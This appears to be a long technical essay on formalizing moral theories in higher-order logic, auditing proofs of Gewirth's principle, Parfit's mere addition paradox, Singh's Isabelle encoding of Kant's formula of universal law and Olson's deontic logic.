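The hardest step is from 4 to 5. Karli may need Jan's money, but it does not follow that Jan ought to provide it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller define a claim right to something as an ideal obligation that nobody interfere with it. To make the proof work, they had to add or sharpen several premises:

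- Seeking the good: if something is possible, it is obligatory on the condition that it is necessarily good for somebody.
- Ought implies ought to can: if something ought to be so, it ought to be an open possibility. The more familiar "ought implies can" already follows from conditions (a) and (b).
- Interference: somebody interferes with a state of affairs if and only if it is no longer an open possibility.
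- Essential agency: anyone who is an agent is an agent from every perspective.
- Contingency: each person may have freedom and well-being, or may lack them.

With these premises, the proof goes from "my freedom and well-being are necessarily good for me" to "I ought to have them", then to "it ought to be possible for me to have them", and finally to "nobody ought to interfere".

Gewirth's premises contain the word "I", which refers to whoever is speaking. To represent it, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller adapt a logic by the philosopher David Kaplan. In this logic, a perspective consists of an agent and a world, and a sentence is indexically valid if it is true from every perspective, at that perspective's own world. "I am speaking" is an example, since it is true whenever anyone says it, although the speaker could have stayed silent. They translate Gewirth's "necessarily good" as "good from every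 perspective".

In an updated version of the proof, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2026) distinguish two conclusions. The weak one is that every agent can truly say "I have a right to freedom and well-being". The strong one is that, from every agent's perspective, all agents have that right. Gewirth needs the strong one, because an egoist could accept that everybody will claim such a right and still recognize only her own. They prove both in Isabelle, and also that an agent has to accept an obligation not to interfere with another agent's freedom and well-being.

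### Four properties of a formalized theory

A formalized ethical theory can have four different properties:

- Its premises have a model, so they do not contradict one another.
- Its proof is valid, so the conclusion follows from the premises.
- Its encoding is accurate, so the formulas mean what the theory means.
- The theory is true.

A machine can check the first two. For Gewirth's premises, Nitpick found a model with one perspective, one individual and two worlds. A second model finder, Nunchaku, had found no model even for the underlying logic, which shows that a failed search is weak evidence of inconsistency. These tools also search only for finite models.

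Isabelle can verify the whole proof on a laptop in under a second. The check assumes that higher-order logic is consistent. *HOL in HOL* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof of this consistency relative to set theory, and an argument that plain Isabelle/HOL is too weak to prove it for a version of the logic with infinitely many objects. An error in Gewirth's premises is far more likely than an inconsistency in higher-order logic or set theory.

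The accuracy of the encoding is where the formalization fails. The premise about seeking the good is, for every person a and state of affairs φ,

◇φ → O( φ | □Good(a, φ) )

Here ◇φ means that φ is possible, in the broader sense given by pv, and □Good(a, φ) means that φ is good for a from every perspective. Now let φ be any state of affairs that may or may not happen, such as Karli cheating Jan:

1. By the premise, φ is obligatory given □Good(a, φ).
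2. By conditions (a) and (b), something can be obligatory in a context only if it holds at some world in that context. There must therefore be a world where □Good(a, φ) is true.
3. □Good(a, φ) concerns all perspectives at once, so it is true at every world or at none. It is therefore true at every world, and Karli's cheating Jan is necessarily good for everybody.
4. This makes φ obligatory in the context of all worlds. By condition (e), it is also an ideal obligation.

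The same argument makes it obligatory that Karli not cheat Jan. Adding the premises about interference and "ought to can" gives everybody a claim right to everything that may or may not happen. Karli then has a right to cheat Jan, and Jan has a right not to be cheated. Neither has to act for a purpose to acquire these rights, so the argument does not need Gewirth's starting point. In the 2018 proof script, the line that supplies a purpose that is good for me relies on the premise about seeking the good, not on the fact that I am acting.

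These results are compatible with Nitpick's model because conflicting obligations do not contradict each other in this logic. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller tested whether whatever is true is also obligatory, but only before they added the premises about goodness. Repeating the test afterwards for contingent states of affairs would have exposed the problem. A machine can therefore help find inaccuracies in an encoding, provided someone thinks of the right test. Singh's axiom, which uses the same deontic logic, carries a related risk of vacuous proofs.

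The premise can be weakened so that it covers only what really is necessarily good for somebody:

◇φ ∧ □Good(a, φ) → O( φ | □Good(a, φ) )

One can still derive Gewirth's conclusion by hand from the revised premises, and the derivation needs his starting point, that I act for a purpose. By essential agency, I am then an agent from every perspective. From each perspective some purpose is good for me, and I need freedom and well-being to achieve it, so freedom and well-being are good for me from every perspective. The rest of the proof is unchanged. The revised premises also have a two-world model in which it is obligatory that I have freedom and well-being, and not obligatory that I lack them.

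Even so, an egoist should not accept the new premise. The function ob is the same for every agent, so the logic cannot express "obligatory from my point of view only". The premise turns what is good for Karli into an obligation that counts for Jan too, which is most of what Gewirth wanted to prove. His step from "I" to "everyone" is purely logical here only because the premise is already impartial.

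The difference matters for a proposal by the computer scientist András Kornai, who suggested in 2014 that Gewirth's principle could keep a highly capable AI from violating human rights. In his proposal, the AI would respect these rights because it would contradict itself if it violated them. With the published premises, the AI could regard both respecting and violating the rights as obligatory without contradiction.

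### What a prover can contribute to a moral dispute

A program can work out which combinations of moral judgments are inconsistent, but it can't check whether a moral theory is true. In *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, Parent and Benzmüller (2024) use system E to examine Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion. This is the claim that, for any large population of people with excellent lives, a much larger one whose members' lives are barely worth living would be better.

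They study a smaller version, the mere addition paradox, with three populations. In A, everyone has an excellent life. A+ adds some people whose lives are worse but still worth living. B is as large as A+, and everyone in it is equally well off, at a level slightly above the average in A+ but below that in A. Three judgments seem plausible:

- A+ is at least as good as A, because adding lives worth living makes nothing worse.
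- B is better than A+, because it has a higher average and more equality.
- A is better than B. Otherwise, repeating the first two steps would lead to the repugnant conclusion.

Parent and Benzmüller translate "A is better than B" as "given a choice between A and B, A is permissible and B is forbidden". The result depends on how the logic ranks worlds and which worlds it counts as best. An optimal world is at least as good as every alternative, while a maximal world has no better alternative. The two can differ when some worlds are incomparable.

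| Condition on the ranking of worlds | Best means optimal | Best means maximal |
|---|---|---|
| None | consistent | consistent |
| No cycles of "better than" | consistent | consistent |
| "Better than" is transitive | consistent | inconsistent if there are finitely many worlds |
| "At least as good as" is transitive | inconsistent | inconsistent if there are finitely many worlds |

The philosopher Larry Temkin proposed escaping the paradox by giving up transitivity. The table shows that a less drastic change that still rules out cycles is enough. Parent and Benzmüller also tried a weakening of transitivity that allows small, unnoticeable differences to add up, but the three judgments were still inconsistent.

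The entries for finitely many worlds needed a human proof because the automated tools confirmed the inconsistency only for models with up to seven worlds and ran out of time on larger ones. Parent and Benzmüller proved by hand that, under either of those two conditions, the judgments require an infinite series of ever better worlds. But allowing such a series can make everything obligatory in some contexts. If every world in a context has a better one, none is best, so "p holds in all the best worlds" is vacuously true for any p.

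## The formula of universal law in dyadic deontic logic

The embedding method used for Gewirth's principle, which is only loosely Kantian, can also express Kant's own test. In 2022, Singh formalized the test by adding about 100 lines of Isabelle code to an existing implementation of Carmo and Jones's deontic logic. Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent had presented that implementation as the first theorem prover for the logic in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018). Singh's paper won the Best Paper Award at KI 2022, the German AI conference. Olson counts it as the one exception to Lindner and Bentzen's remark that formalizing Kant's first formula remained an open problem.

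### The definitions

Singh writes a maxim M as a triple (C, A, G), meaning "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". Karli's maxim is "when I am short of money, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, to get some easy money". C and G are statements that are true or false at each possible world. A needs an agent before it becomes a statement, so A(Karli) is "Karli makes a false promise". The other definitions, for a maxim M and an agent s, are:

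- Willing: C → A(s). If the circumstances hold, s does the act.
- Effectiveness: (C → A(s)) ↔ G. The goal comes about if s wills the maxim, and otherwise does not.
- Failure to universalize: at every world, (∀p p wills M) → ¬(M is effective for s). Wherever everybody wills the maxim, it is not effective for s.
- Well-formedness: ¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s)). Singh explains this as the requirement that the circumstances not contain the act or the goal.
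- Formula of universal law: for every M and s, if M is well-formed for s at every world, then if M fails to universalize for s, M is prohibited for s at every world.

Singh's paper puts "at every world" in front of willing and effectiveness too, but the formulas above follow the Isabelle proofs, which evaluate willing at one world at a time.

The definition of effectiveness is meant to capture Korsgaard's practical reading. In a world where everybody wills the maxim, s wills it too, so the maxim is effective there if and only if its goal comes about. A maxim therefore fails to universalize if its goal does not come about in any world where everybody wills the maxim.

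The well-formedness condition keeps the axiom consistent. Singh's example of a badly formed maxim is "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", which cannot guide anyone's action. Singh regards the need for this condition as a philosophical discovery that the system helped make. The condition is also needed for a logical reason, because if the circumstances already include the act, prohibiting it in those circumstances makes something impossible obligatory, which Carmo and Jones's logic does not allow.

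### Eight tests and two models

Singh compared the system with the bare deontic logic and with Kroy's formula, using eight tests based on the philosophical literature. The bare logic passes none of them.

| Test | Requirement | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger than the base logic | The formula does not already follow from the deontic logic | pass | pass |
| Universal obligation | What is obligatory for one person is obligatory for everyone | pass | pass |
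| No contradictory obligations | Nobody ought both to do something and not to do it | fail | pass |
| Distribution | "You ought to do A and B" is equivalent to "you ought to do A and you ought to do B" | fail | pass |
| Impossible to universalize | Acts that not everyone can do are prohibited | fail | pass |
| Maxims | The system evaluates maxims, not bare acts | fail | pass |
| Conventional acts | The system can prohibit acts such as false promising | fail | pass |
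| Natural acts | The system can prohibit acts such as murder | fail | pass |

For the first test, Nitpick found a one-person, one-world countermodel to the formula in the base logic. After Singh added the formula as an axiom, Nitpick found a two-person, one-world model of the whole system. The axioms are therefore consistent, but as with Gewirth's principle, consistency does not establish that they mean what their author intended.

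### Lies and jokes

Singh's first application comes from Korsgaard's *The Right to Lie* (1986). Korsgaard argues that lies in general, like false promises, fail the test because they work only if people believe them. A joke can also be a false story, but its purpose is to amuse, which it can do without deceiving anybody.

Singh's proof that lying is prohibited has five assumptions:

1. The maxim has the form (C, A, G).
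2. It is well-formed for everyone at every world.
3. It is a lie. The act is to knowingly utter a falsehood, and the goal requires somebody to believe it.
4. If everyone utters a given falsehood, nobody believes it. Singh calls this the convention of trust.
5. The circumstances hold at every world.

The intended argument begins by supposing that everyone wills the maxim. The circumstances hold (assumption 5), so everyone utters the falsehood. Nobody believes it (assumption 4), but the goal requires somebody to believe it (assumption 3). The goal therefore does not come about, so the maxim fails to universalize and the axiom prohibits it.

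For jokes, Singh replaces assumption 3 with the assumption that the goal does not require anyone to believe the falsehood. Isabelle then proves that the maxim is permissible. Singh concludes that the system can draw Korsgaard's distinction from a few uncontroversial facts.

### The murderer at the door

The second application, which Ganascia also encoded, is the case of a murderer who asks where his victim is. Critics of Kant argue that if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing the answers and search the house. The maxim of lying to protect the victim would then fail.

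Korsgaard replies that a murderer who expects to learn something by asking must think you don't know what he is planning. Even if he knows that everyone lies to murderers, he does not expect you to lie, because he thinks you take him for an ordinary visitor. The lie would therefore still work if everyone told it, so the murderer, in Korsgaard's words, "has created a situation which universalization cannot reach".

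This defence covers only the formula of universal law. Korsgaard thinks that Kant's second formula, which requires people to treat humanity as an end, forbids every lie, because nobody can agree to a transaction while being deceived about what it is. The defence also covers only murderers who hide their intentions. If the murderer announces them, Korsgaard advises refusing to answer. Philosophy, et cetera (2010), a philosophy blog, objects that a Nazi looking for a hidden Jew would respond to a refusal by searching the house.

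It is also doubtful that Kant's essay on the case applies the formula of universal law at all. *Bidding farewell to Kant's murderer at the door* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) places the essay in the philosophy of law. Kant argues there that a right to lie would undermine the possibility of contracts, an argument Michaelis had already published in 1750. If this reading is correct, Korsgaard and Singh can permit the lie under the formula without explaining away Kant's answer in the essay.

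Singh's proof has six assumptions:

1. The murderer's maxim is well-formed.
2. My maxim of lying to him is well-formed.
3. The victim is protected only if the murderer believes that she is not at home.
4. If one person thinks another is uttering a sentence as a falsehood, the first does not believe the sentence.
5. If a maxim is universalized, and one person thinks another believes the circumstances hold, then the first thinks the other does the act.
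6. There is a murderer at the door at every world.

Assumption 5 contains Korsgaard's argument. The murderer does not think I believe I am talking to a murderer, so the assumption gives him no reason to expect a lie.

Pruss (2000), in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, thinks Korsgaard's argument fails. If everyone who is talking to a murderer lies, and the murderer knows that I am talking to a murderer, he can work out that I will lie, whatever he thinks I know. Korsgaard's argument succeeds only if the universal law is "lie when you believe you are talking to a murderer", and Pruss argues that maxims normally refer to the facts, not the agent's beliefs about them. For example, a philanthropist who wants to fund good scientists has not achieved her aim if she funds a quack she believes in. A friend who wanted to help her act on her maxim would correct the mistake.

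Pruss also describes a drug that cures a common disease but kills patients with a rarer one that doctors easily mistake for it. "Give the drug to patients who have the common disease, to make people happier" is a good maxim. But if every doctor gave the drug to patients they believed had that disease, the deaths could outweigh the cures and defeat the purpose. Pruss concludes that putting beliefs into a maxim before universalizing it can give the wrong verdict. However, doctors can only act on their beliefs, and if they confuse the two diseases this often, the failure of the maxim that includes beliefs may be a useful warning.

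Singh's system combines both versions of the argument. Its definition of willing, C → A(s), follows Pruss's version, since it makes an agent lie whenever a murderer is at the door, whether or not the agent knows it. But assumption 5 follows Korsgaard's version, since it depends on what the agent believes. Suppose a designer changed assumption 5 to "if a maxim is universalized, and one person believes the circumstances hold, that person thinks everyone else does the act". The murderer knows he is a murderer, so he would then expect a lie. By assumption 4 he would not believe it, and by assumption 3 the victim would not be protected. To encode Korsgaard's argument consistently, the designer would have to make C "I believe that there is a murderer at the door".

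### Every well-formed maxim is prohibited

Singh meant Isabelle to check the arguments above, but the printed proofs do not depend on them. The following audit is a new, unpublished derivation from the definitions in Singh's paper.

The problem is in the definition of well-formedness. In ordinary logic, C → G is false in only one case, when C is true and G is false. The formula ¬(C → G) therefore does not mean "C does not entail G". At any given world, it means "C is true and G is false". The axiom applies only to maxims that are well-formed at every world, so:

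1. C is true at every world, while G and A(s) are false at every world.
2. C → A(s) is therefore false at every world, so s never wills the maxim.
3. There is therefore no world where everybody wills it.
4. "Wherever everybody wills the maxim, it is not effective" is vacuously true, so the maxim fails to universalize.
5. The axiom prohibits it.

No step depends on what the circumstances, act and goal are. The axiom would also prohibit "when I see someone hungry, I will share my food so that they can eat" if that maxim were well-formed. It is not, because there are possible worlds where nobody is hungry and others where people share their food. Karli's false promise is not well-formed either, since that would require her to be short of money in every possible world and never make the promise or get the money in any of them. The axiom therefore applies only to maxims that the agent acts on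 in no possible world, and it prohibits every maxim it applies to.

The printed proof that lying is prohibited confirms this. Isabelle requires each step of such a proof to name the assumptions it uses. This proof cites assumptions 1, 2 and 5 and the axiom, but not assumption 3, which says that the maxim is a lie, or assumption 4, the convention of trust. Isabelle would still accept the proof without them. Even assumption 5 is unnecessary, because it follows from assumption 2.

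Nitpick's countermodel to the formula in the base logic has the same pattern. At its only world, the circumstances are true and the act and the goal are false. Both outputs suggest that Singh's Isabelle code used the definition printed in the paper. If the code contained a different definition, the audit would apply only to the paper.

### The two proofs of permission

The proofs about jokes and the murderer have a worse problem, because their assumptions are inconsistent with the axiom. Both proofs assume that the maxim is well-formed at every world, and the axiom then implies that the maxim is prohibited. But both conclude that it is permissible, meaning not prohibited (Singh names the first result "joking_not_prohibited").

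For jokes, the contradiction comes from assumptions 1 to 3, the only ones the proof cites. If a joke's goal does not require belief, the goal could come about without anyone believing the falsehood, so it must come about in some world. But if the maxim is well-formed at every world, there is no such world. On this reading, no well-formed maxim can be a joke, and because the assumptions contradict each other, they would also prove that joking is prohibited.

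The murderer proof cites only assumptions 1 and 6, that the murderer's maxim is well-formed and that he is at the door at every world. Neither concerns my lie, so it would be surprising if they implied that it is permissible, though they would if they contradicted each other. This would happen, for example, if the act in the murderer's maxim were coming to the door, because well-formedness would then require him to come to the door at no world. Whatever the cause, assumption 2 and the axiom already imply that my lie is prohibited.

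Singh notes next to the proof that the common-sense assumptions go unused because they are too weak to produce a prohibition. Failing to derive a prohibition does not show that an act is permissible, however, and because the axiom is a one-way implication, even a corrected version could not prove that a joke or a lie to a murderer is permissible. Nitpick could confirm that no prohibition follows by finding a model in which the background facts hold and the maxim is not prohibited.

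### What happens to the eight tests

Singh's system prohibits every well-formed maxim, so it passes the tests about conventional acts, natural acts and acts that are impossible to universalize. It could pass them without any facts about trust or murder. This does not affect the test about maxims, which concerns their format, although a maxim's goal makes no difference to the verdict.

Assessing the other tests requires knowing what "prohibited" means, which none of the paper's six definitions specifies. The natural definition is that s ought not to will the maxim. For a well-formed maxim, "s does not will it" is true at every world. The axiom then amounts to the claim that whatever is true at every world is obligatory.

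This claim adds very little to the conditions on obligation that Benzmüller and colleagues list. Suppose that Y is obligatory in some context X:

1. By conditions (b) and (d), "if X then Y" is obligatory in the context of all worlds. Call this Z.
2. By condition (e), Z is also obligatory in the narrower context consisting of the worlds where Z holds.
3. By condition (d) again, "Z or not Z" is obligatory in the context of all worlds.

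So if anything is obligatory, the axiom is true. Singh's formula passes the first test because the base logic allows worlds in which nothing is obligatory, but the formula adds only that something is obligatory.

Singh's axiom is too weak to guarantee the remaining three properties, because it is true in two models where they fail. The first model has a single world, where Karli repays her loan and Tom does not repay his, and something is obligatory exactly when it is true. Karli then ought to repay, but it is not the case that Tom ought to. The other two properties fail in a model with two worlds, where Karli repays in only one of them and everything possible is obligatory. Karli then ought to repay and ought not to repay, but it is not obligatory that she both repay and not repay.

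The reported passes could still be correct if Singh's test formulas cover only well-formed maxims. Such a maxim can never be obligatory, because there is no world where the agent acts on it and nothing impossible is obligatory. All three properties would then hold vacuously.

None of the eight tests checks that a harmless maxim is not prohibited. One such test would have exposed the problem. For example, Singh could have tried to prove in Isabelle that sharing food is prohibited, assuming only that the maxim is well-formed.

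### A repair

The error is probably a misplaced quantifier. Singh wanted to exclude maxims whose circumstances entail the act or the goal. "C does not entail G" means that at least one world has C without G, whereas the printed condition requires every world to have C without G. With ◇ for "at some world", the intended condition is

◇( C ∧ ¬G ) ∧ ◇( C ∧ ¬A(s) )

Correcting this is not sufficient. If willing also means "C → A(s) at every world", as in the paper's printed definition, then the new condition again implies that s does not will the maxim, and every well-formed maxim is prohibited as before. Willing has to be a fact about one world at a time. Three other changes are needed:

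- C and G should depend on the agent, as A does. If C is the fixed statement "Karli is short of money", the universalized world is one where everybody makes false promises whenever Karli is short of money. The law should be U = ∀p ( C(p) → A(p) ), or "everyone who is short of money makes a false promise".
- The test should consider only worlds where the agent is in the circumstances. In a world where nobody is short of money, everyone satisfies C → A trivially. If Karli is also getting easy money there, the existing definition counts the false promise as universalizable.
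- The universalized world must be possible, and the agent must be able to achieve the goal when not everyone acts on the maxim. Without these conditions, the test would condemn winning a race and plans that would fail anyway.

With □ for "at every world", a maxim then fails to universalize if

◇( U ∧ C(s) ) ∧ □( U ∧ C(s) → ¬G(s) ) ∧ ◇( C(s) ∧ A(s) ∧ G(s) )

In words, the universalized world is possible, s never reaches the goal in it, and s can reach the goal in some other world.

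The false promise can be illustrated with three worlds in which Karli and Tom are both short of money. In the first, both make false promises and neither gets a loan. In the second, only Karli makes a false promise, and she gets a loan. In the third, neither makes a promise. Karli's maxim is now well-formed and fails to universalize. Without the premise about trust, a designer could add a fourth world where both make false promises and Karli still gets her loan, and her maxim would pass. The verdict now depends on the background facts, as it should. As with Hooker and Kim's formula, the designer still has to exclude worlds where Karli is the only person short of money, because in those worlds everyone in her circumstances could lie without making lenders suspicious.

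This version drops the test that prohibits any act that is impossible to universalize. That seems a reasonable trade-off, since the test would prohibit winning a race. A designer who also wanted the logical reading could add a separate rule for acts that depend on a practice that would no longer exist if those acts became universal law.

The repair still does not separate lies from jokes. Singh's definition of willing contains C and A but not G, so it treats willing a lie the same as willing a joke that uses the same false sentence in the same circumstances. If "prohibited" means that the agent ought not to will the maxim, then either both are prohibited or neither is.

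The axiom would also prohibit some harmless acts. Suppose somebody gives a tenth of their income to charity to stand out as more generous than their neighbours. If everyone in their position did this, nobody would stand out, so the maxim fails. The axiom would then prohibit the giving itself, even for someone who gives to feed the hungry. Since the axiom covers every possible triple, one could condemn almost any act by pairing it with the goal of being one of the few who do it.

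To avoid this, the prohibition must apply to doing an act for a purpose, not to the act alone. The repaired condition also requires only that the act and the goal can occur together, not that the act brings about the goal. Olson's logic has separate operators for acting for a purpose and for causing a result.

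## Purposes, causes and contradictions in conception: Olson's logic

Olson's Formula of the Universal Law Logic, published in April 2026, applies each verdict to an act done for a purpose, which Singh's axiom does not. It also has an operator for causation, so it can express "this act no longer achieves its purpose" as a formula that can contradict another formula. Olson gives proofs by hand about false promising, murder and never helping others, and reports no implementation.

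### Operators and rules

The logic adds four operators to the usual "and", "not", "all" and "some":

- Does(a, b): agent a does act b. Its negation means that a omits b.
- Causes(φ, ψ): somebody's doing or omitting something, φ, brings about ψ.
- Wills(a, φ): a is committed to making φ true.
- For(φ, ψ): the agent does or omits something, φ, in order to bring about ψ. This is a maxim.

"Permissible", "impermissible" and "obligatory" apply only to formulas that begin with For. Six rules connect the operators. With names in place of Olson's numbers, they are:

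- Causation: from Causes(φ, ψ), infer φ → ψ.
- Consistency: from Wills(a, φ), infer ¬Wills(a, ¬φ).
- Entailment: from φ → ψ, infer Wills(a, φ) → Wills(a, ψ).
- Necessity: willing anything requires certain facts, such as that the agent is alive.
- Action: from For(φ, ψ), infer φ, and that the agent wills ψ.
- Means: from For(φ, ψ), infer Causes(φ, ψ).

The Means rule is based on Korsgaard's account of what it is to will an end.

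### Turning Karli's plan into a law

Karli's maxim is to make Jan a false promise in order to have travel money:

For( Does(Karli, falsePromise(Jan)), HasTravelMoney(Karli) )

The universalization procedure works as follows:

1. List the agent and every name in the purpose. Here that is only Karli.
2. List the names that occur only in the act. Here that is Jan.
3. Replace each name with a variable, such as x for Karli and y for Jan.
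4. Put "for all" in front of the variables from the first list and "there is" in front of those from the second.
5. Make willing the purpose the condition and doing the act the consequence.

The result is

∀x ( Wills(x, HasTravelMoney(x)) → ∃y Does(x, falsePromise(y)) )

or "everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody".

The procedure gives a sensible law here, but the result depends on how the designer divides a sentence into names and predicates. Suppose Karli buys a ticket to Paris in order to be in Paris. If the designer writes the purpose as In(Karli, Paris), the law is that everyone who wills to be in a place buys a ticket to that place. If the designer writes InParis(Karli), the name "Paris" occurs only in the act, and the law becomes that everyone who wills to be in Paris buys a ticket to somewhere. A predicate can also hide a person's name. The procedure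 would leave "has money for Karli's trip" unchanged, so the law would apply to hardly anyone except Karli.

### The false-promise proof

The proof uses three background facts:

- Others: somebody besides Karli wills to have travel money.
- Belief: promising somebody to repay causes one to have travel money only if that person believes the promise.
- No liars: people believe such promises only if nobody makes a false one.

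Olson admits that the first is a strong assumption, and defends it on the ground that Karli can never be certain that nobody shares her goal. The proof then supposes that Karli wills both the universal law and her own maxim:

1. Somebody else wills to have travel money, so under the law somebody makes a false promise. By Entailment, Karli wills that somebody does.
2. By No liars and Entailment, she wills that nobody believes promises to repay.
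3. By Belief and Entailment, she wills that promising to repay does not cause anyone to have travel money.
4. This covers her own false promise to Jan, so she wills that it does not cause her to have travel money.
5. By Consistency, she does not will that it causes her to have travel money.
6. But she also wills her maxim. By Means and Entailment, she wills that her false promise does cause her to have travel money.

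Lines 5 and 6 are contradictory, so the maxim is impermissible. A theorem prover would reject line 4, because Belief contains the function "promise" and Karli's maxim contains a different function, "falsePromise". The designer can fix this by stating Belief for every kind of promise.

The proof fits the account of Kant's test in Kleingeld's *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (2017). On this account, the words "at the same time" in Kant's formula require an agent to be able to will together that the maxim be her own and that it be a universal law. Kleingeld's simplest example of a contradiction in willing is someone who wills to eat chocolate and wills that nobody eat chocolate. Olson's test has the same form, since Wills(Karli, M) and Wills(Karli, UL(M)) are separate premises, where M is the maxim and UL(M) its universal law.

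Olson defines a contradiction in conception as a case where these premises and the background facts Γ imply that the agent wills both a causal claim and its negation:

Γ, Wills(a, M), Wills(a, UL(M)) ⊢ Wills(a, Causes(φ, ψ)) ∧ Wills(a, ¬Causes(φ, ψ))

This definition describes the false-promise proof correctly, but it does not separate contradictions in conception from other contradictions. Contradictory premises imply every formula, including the one on the right, so every maxim that leads to a contradiction satisfies the definition. This includes the maxim of never helping others, which Olson classifies as a contradiction in the will. A better criterion would be whether one can derive the contradiction without Necessity, the rule about what every will requires.

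### A contradiction without the universal law

A maxim that fails Kant's test should be consistent with the background facts until one adds the universal law. Karli's is not. The following derivation, which is not in Olson's paper, uses only her maxim, two of the background facts and the rules:

1. Suppose Karli makes Jan a false promise in order to have travel money. By Means, the promise causes her to have it.
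2. By Belief, Jan believes the promise.
3. By No liars, nobody makes a false promise.
4. By Action, Karli makes a false promise.

The two facts imply that nobody ever gets travel money by making a false promise, even if everyone else is honest. If Karli wills her maxim, then by Entailment she wills both that she makes a false promise and that she does not. This violates Consistency, and the derivation does not use the universal law.

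Korsgaard and Kleingeld both stress that Kant did not think immoral acts were contradictory in themselves. False promises often work in the actual world because enough other people keep their promises. Korsgaard's test is meant to detect acts that work only because they are exceptional, but Olson's facts also rule out the exceptional case.

The same facts condemn honest borrowers. Suppose Karli fully intends to repay Jan, and Tom, whom neither of them knows, once made a false promise to Ann. A second new derivation shows what follows:

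1. Tom has made a false promise, so by No liars nobody believes promises to repay.
2. By Belief, Karli's honest promise to Jan does not cause her to have travel money.
3. By Entailment, if Karli wills her maxim, she also wills that her promise does not cause her to have the money.
4. By Means and Entailment, she wills that it does.

This is a contradiction by Consistency, so Karli's honest promise is impermissible. One false promise anywhere makes it wrong for anyone to get travel money by promising to repay it. This derivation doesn't use the universal law either.

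The fault is in the premise "No liars", which is stronger than Korsgaard's claim that people believe promises only if they are "normally true". She also notes that practices survive some violations. Olson concedes that promising survives occasional defeats, that "all" and "some" cannot express this, and that future work will need quantifiers such as "few" and "most".

But the false-promise proof does not need "most". One could replace No liars with the premise that if everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to repay, nobody believes promises to repay. The universal law then directly implies that nobody believes them, and the rest of Olson's proof still works. Without the law, Karli's maxim no longer contradicts the facts, because somebody else may want travel money and get it honestly. Tom's false promise also no longer leads the test to condemn honest borrowers.

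This premise is too weak to describe real lenders, who would lose trust long before every traveller lied. But a premise with "most" has another problem. Suppose lenders believe promises as long as most promises are true, and 5% of borrowers want the money for travel. If they all lie, 95% of promises may still be true, so lenders go on believing them and Karli gets her money. Her maxim passes because its purpose is so specific. Olson left circumstances out of maxims to prevent this kind of tailoring, but an agent can tailor the purpose too. Hooker and Kim's generality requirement would help if Karli would also lie to get money for rent, since her purpose would then be to have money for any use.

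### Murder and surgery

In Olson's second example, Karli plans to murder Jan, a rival candidate, in order to be hired over Jan and hold the job securely. The names of Jan and the job both occur in the purpose, so "for all" applies to both. The law is that whenever someone wills to be hired over another candidate and hold a job securely, they murder that candidate. Olson adds two background facts:

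- Murdering a rival causes one to be hired and to hold the job securely only if nobody murders oneself.
- Somebody else wills to be hired over Karli and hold the same job securely.

Under the law, this other person murders Karli, so Karli's murder of Jan does not get her a secure job. If she wills the law, she wills that the murder does not get her the job, but by willing her maxim she also wills that it does.

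This proof is better than the one about promising because it requires the universal law. Without that law, nothing implies that anyone murders Karli, so her plan may succeed. Like Korsgaard's version of the case, the proof depends on the word "securely". If Karli only wants to be hired, the first fact does not apply and Olson's premises yield no contradiction.

Korsgaard suggests a different argument, which does not rely on security. If people routinely murdered their way into jobs, employers would change how they choose candidates, perhaps by keeping their names secret. A designer could add this as a background fact, and Karli's murder would then fail even as a way of being hired. The added fact would not make a murder out of revenge fail, because the killer needs nothing from an employer.

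Olson contrasts Karli the murderer, who kills Jan with a knife, with Karli the surgeon, who cuts into Jan, a willing patient, to save her life. If every surgeon did this, cutting would still save lives, so Olson concludes that the surgeon's maxim is permissible. A rule against harm would need an exception for surgery, but Olson's logic distinguishes the two cases by their purpose.

Olson does not prove this permission. The usual way to prove it would be to construct a model, but the logic has rules of inference and no full semantics, so it doesn't define what counts as a model. Olson leaves a model-theoretic account to future work.

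### Which facts hold in the imagined world?

Better premises about trust would not be enough, because the Entailment rule is too strong. Suppose Karli works in a café in order to have travel money. The universal law is that everyone who wills to have travel money works in a café. Suppose the background facts include that Tom also wills to have travel money but drives a taxi instead:

1. Tom's case makes the universal law false.
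2. In ordinary logic, a false statement implies every statement, so the law implies its own negation.
3. By Entailment, if Karli wills the law, she also wills its negation.
4. This violates Consistency, so working in a café is impermissible.

By the same argument, any maxim fails the test if somebody with the same purpose does not in fact follow it. Entailment brings all the actual facts into the universalized world, including those that the universal law is supposed to change.

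Olson describes Entailment as common in modal logic, but the standard version applies only when φ → ψ is a theorem of the logic, not whenever it is true. Kleingeld attributes a similarly limited principle to Kant, under which someone who wills x also wills y if they know that x "necessarily and immediately" implies y.

A designer could limit Entailment to theorems and a list of causal laws, such as Belief and the weaker premise about trust. The repaired false-promise proof needs nothing else. The murder proof also needs the particular fact that somebody else wants the job, so the designer has to decide which particular facts to keep in the universalized world. A designer of Powers's machine has to make the same decision about its default rules.

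The Means rule has a related fault. Olson explains the rule by saying that a rational agent must believe the act is a cause of the purpose, but the rule implies that it actually is one. Together with Action and Causation, it implies that everyone who acts for a purpose achieves it. A surgeon could then never operate in order to save a patient who dies anyway. If the background facts include the patient's death, the operation becomes impermissible.

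*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention in a way that avoids this. In its example, a robot surgeon operates to save a patient but unintentionally causes the patient's death. The definition depends on the agent's own causal model, which may be wrong. The corresponding change to Olson's logic would replace Means with a rule that someone who wills a maxim also wills that the act cause the purpose. The proofs about promising and murder use nothing stronger than this rule.

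### Permissible unless a contradiction appears

The rule that produces the verdicts is

Γ ⊢ Perm(M) if and only if Γ, Wills(a, UL(M)), Wills(a, M) ⊬ ⊥

where ⊬ means "do not imply". Olson's default, that whatever one cannot prove permissible is not permissible, sounds cautious, as though the program would forbid anything it did not understand. But a maxim counts as provably permissible whenever no contradiction is derivable, so missing information leads to permission. If the designer forgets to add that somebody else wants the job, the program permits Karli to murder Jan.

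Redescribing the act can have the same effect. In Olson's example, someone describes the murder as "Karli destroys a collection of cells", which is true but too general. The program then finds no contradiction unless a background fact connects destroying cells with losing a job. Olson grants that choosing the right description may require moral judgment, so the logic may reduce the need for human moral intuition without removing it.

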